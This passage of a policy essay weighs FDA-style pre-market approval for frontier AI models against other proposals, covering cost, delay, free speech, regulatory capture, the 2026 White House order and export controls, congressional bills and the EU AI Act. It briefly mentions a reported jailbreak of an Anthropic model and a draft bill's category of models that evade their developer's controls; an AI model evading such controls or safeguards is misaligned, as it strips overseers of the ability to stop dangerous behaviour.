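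Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that the worst harms might be hard to reverse, which is a serious weakness of learning step by step. The case for starting with pre-market approval is therefore stronger if such harms could occur before regulators have learned from lighter rules what to test.

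## Cost, delay and regulatory capture, and how other proposals deal with them

An early approval requirement has drawbacks even if the regulator never encounters a dangerous model. Developers pay for tests, users wait for products, and the regulator may come to depend on the companies it judges.

### Who can afford approval

A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. In their paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop accept that only large corporations can afford the FDA's strictest procedures. This can lead to monopolies, high drug prices and research focused on whatever is most profitable. To limit these effects in AI, they suggest lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, help with compliance, and shorter routes to approval. They leave open whether small companies should be able to sell technologies with severe risks.

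Cost is a weak objection to pre-market approval of frontier models. If a tester costs $25,000 a month, the 43 to 420 person-months that specialists estimated for one model would cost between $1.1 million and $10.5 million. The developer would also have to pay to produce its own evidence. Even if the total reached $50 million, it would be about 0.05% of the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning between them in August 2026.

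The objection is stronger for applications. A small firm that builds medical software on someone else's model might have to run a trial that costs more than the product will ever earn, even if the model already had general approval.

Lighter duties for small developers are also risky, because a company with few customers can still own a model that is good at breaking into computers. It would be safer to base exemptions on what a model can do than on the size of its developer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, uses both criteria. It focuses on the most advanced models and varies the duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

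The White House planned a different exemption for its own voluntary reviews. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the reviews would leave out cheaper models that people can download. These models may be less capable than the best closed ones, but developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

### Delay and free speech

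The technology policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think that the FDA's caution has killed many people. Their main example in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) is propranolol, a beta blocker, a type of drug for high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Thierer and Chilson cite expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. They also note that in 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments.

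They attribute the delays to officials' incentives. If an approved drug injures someone, the public blames the FDA, but hardly anyone blames it for a patient who died waiting for a drug to be approved. An AI regulator would face the same pressure. None of Stein and Dunlop's 16 recommendations would require it to measure the harm its delays cause.

Thierer and Chilson point out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates the regulatory delay, because the drug figure includes the company's own laboratory work and trials. But a model's short life limits how long a review can take. A 30-day review would take up roughly 7–10% of that life, and a six-month review 40–60%.

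The harm from waiting also depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient may have no other treatment, while someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. If a new model would bring an extra $2 billion of benefits a month, a one-month review is worthwhile when it has more than a 2% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. Thierer and Chilson are right that a safety evaluation should count delayed benefits, but nobody can reliably estimate that chance, which is the uncertainty Carpenter and Ezell describe.

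The critics' examples also leave out the harm that delay has prevented. While the FDA waited for better evidence on thalidomide, doctors in other countries discovered that the drug caused birth defects. Stein and Dunlop add that the FDA has kept its powers because it balances safety with access, for instance by approving drugs with severe risks when the benefits are large. The reputation it gained this way, they argue, led Congress to give it more powers. This history is plausible, but it does not show that the public would trust an AI model more because a regulator had approved it.

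Thierer and Chilson also raise a legal objection. AI models produce text and images, so they may have some protection under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Requiring developers to get permission before release would then look like a prior restraint, where the government stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow that.

If the courts agreed, Stein and Dunlop's burden of proof would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt decision by a judge. A government could reply that it was regulating what a model can do, such as break into a hospital's network, not the ideas in its output. That defence would work better for an approval requirement limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons than for one that also covered stereotypes or misinformation.

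### Capture by industry and by politicians

When a product is new, many of the people who understand it work for the industry that makes it, so the FDA asks outside consultants and advisory committees for help. In principle, committee members with a conflict of interest may not take part, but Stein and Dunlop report that the agency regularly waives this rule because it needs their knowledge. In one scandal, the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while companies were paying it to help them sell opioids.

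Stein and Dunlop also write that about 25% of committee members had conflicts of interest "in the past five years". Their source is a 2008 article in the medical journal JAMA, so the figure cannot describe the five years before their report or show how common such conflicts are today.

As a remedy, they recommend that large developers pay mandatory fees to the regulator. Yet in the same paper they cite research on auditing to show that oversight uncovers more problems when it does not rely heavily on industry's expertise and funding. These positions are compatible only if mandatory fees make the regulator less dependent on industry than other payments would. They do in one respect, because a company can replace an auditor it hires but cannot withhold a fee that the law requires.

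Fees can still make a regulator more dependent on the companies it regulates. Companies pay about half of the FDA's budget, and Congress has to renew the main drug and device fees every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its review-time targets with the industry. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge. If five developers split half its budget equally, each would supply a tenth of the total, and the regulator would have a reason to worry about any of them failing or moving abroad. Legislators could reduce this problem by fixing the fee in law, charging it whether or not a model passes, and making up any shortfall from taxes.

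Stein and Dunlop's other remedies are a body of independent academic and government experts, and a role for the public through consultations, panels or juries. The experts would help most, because they could challenge a developer's account of its own tests. A public panel is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. Its members could judge whether a model is dangerous only by relying on whoever explained the evidence to them.

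None of this deals with capture by politicians. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the center models before release since 2024. But events in 2026 suggest that a voluntary system can also become a political tool.

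### The White House and informal licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a requirement to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". According to Thierer and Chilson, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then subtly retreated from this by promising to empower innovators and not bureaucracy.

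The White House abruptly postponed an executive order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and President Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June. Under the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

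By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Foreign nationals could no longer use them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this impossible to enforce, so it shut the models down for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the decision to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The administration was already in a dispute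 with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real reason.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer. The evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI described a request and not an order, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its main products and had good reason to agree.

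The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Juan Londoño opposes FDA-style approval in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) and expects it to bring regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. But he thinks the White House's system might be even worse. The FDA has to make technical decisions about specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined. Under a formal system, the regulator would also give public reasons and companies could appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

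Londoño's argument supports clear legislation, but not necessarily pre-market approval. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need the regulator's consent before a very large training run and again before release. Requiring approval before training addresses a weakness in Stein and Dunlop's design, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the regulator would have to base its first decision on the developer's plans, security and record with earlier models. Salvador lists the regulatory burden among the main obstacles and looks for ways to let clearly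 safe models skip the process.

The campaign group ControlAI goes further in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It would require licences for training above set levels of computing power and would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. Delay is the purpose of regulation under this plan. The regulator would not have to judge whether a superintelligent model is safe, but would still have to recognise such a model before a developer finished it.

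The European Union supervises models without requiring approval for each release. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

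This system adds no routine delay, but the Commission might not act until after a risk has spread. In 2023 Stein and Dunlop expected the Act to create the equivalent of an approval gate for many high-risk applications. The Act has no such gate for the underlying models, which is where they thought the EU could learn most from their work.

Most of the 2026 proposals in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring government approval for every release. A House bill from July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill that would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe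 models*). Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, makes blocking a model much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A judge in Washington, DC, would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), so the government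 would have to prove its case.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition prevents the crudest form of bribery, but evaluators would still have the usual motive to please a client. A mandatory fee paid to a public regulator would avoid this motive.

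Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic admitted that a passage on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it, but that would not change the test for blocking a model.

The latest plan is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The government would get emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on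 the bill's text. As of early December 2026, federal law still does not require developers to get approval before they release a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers review | Who must prove what | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and Dunlop | Regulator | Planned release of a frontier model | Developer: the model is safe enough | Yes, by refusing approval |
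| *Certified Safe* | Regulator | Very large training run, then release | Developer: it is safe to proceed | Yes, and training too |
| ControlAI | Regulator | Computing power above set levels | Developer: the model is safe | Yes, and training too |
| White House order | NSA director sets the threshold | Advanced hacking ability | No formal burden | Not under the order, but it used export controls |
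| Senate draft | Government, then a court if challenged | Most advanced capabilities | Not settled | Yes, for certain unsafe models |
| Anthropic draft | Judge | Periodic evaluations | Government: imminent catastrophic risk | Only if the judge agrees |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Government | Serious and immediate danger | Awaits the bill's text | Yes, in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Suspected breach or serious risk | Developer documents its safety work; Commission justifies restrictions | Yes, but no routine approval |

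The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives some useful help with making a pathogen but cannot tell whether a novice could finish making it. Stein and Dunlop's approval gate would require the developer to do more tests, because it has not shown that the model is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably fail to prove an imminent risk, so the developer could go ahead.

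Requiring a judge's consent to delay a release protects companies from political refusals and fits American free-speech law better, but it gives developers little reason to resolve doubts about the release. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting a regulator pause a release for 30 days while the developer answers specific questions and requiring a judge's consent for any longer delay. To extend the pause, the government would have to show that a serious question remained open, which is easier than proving that a catastrophe is imminent.
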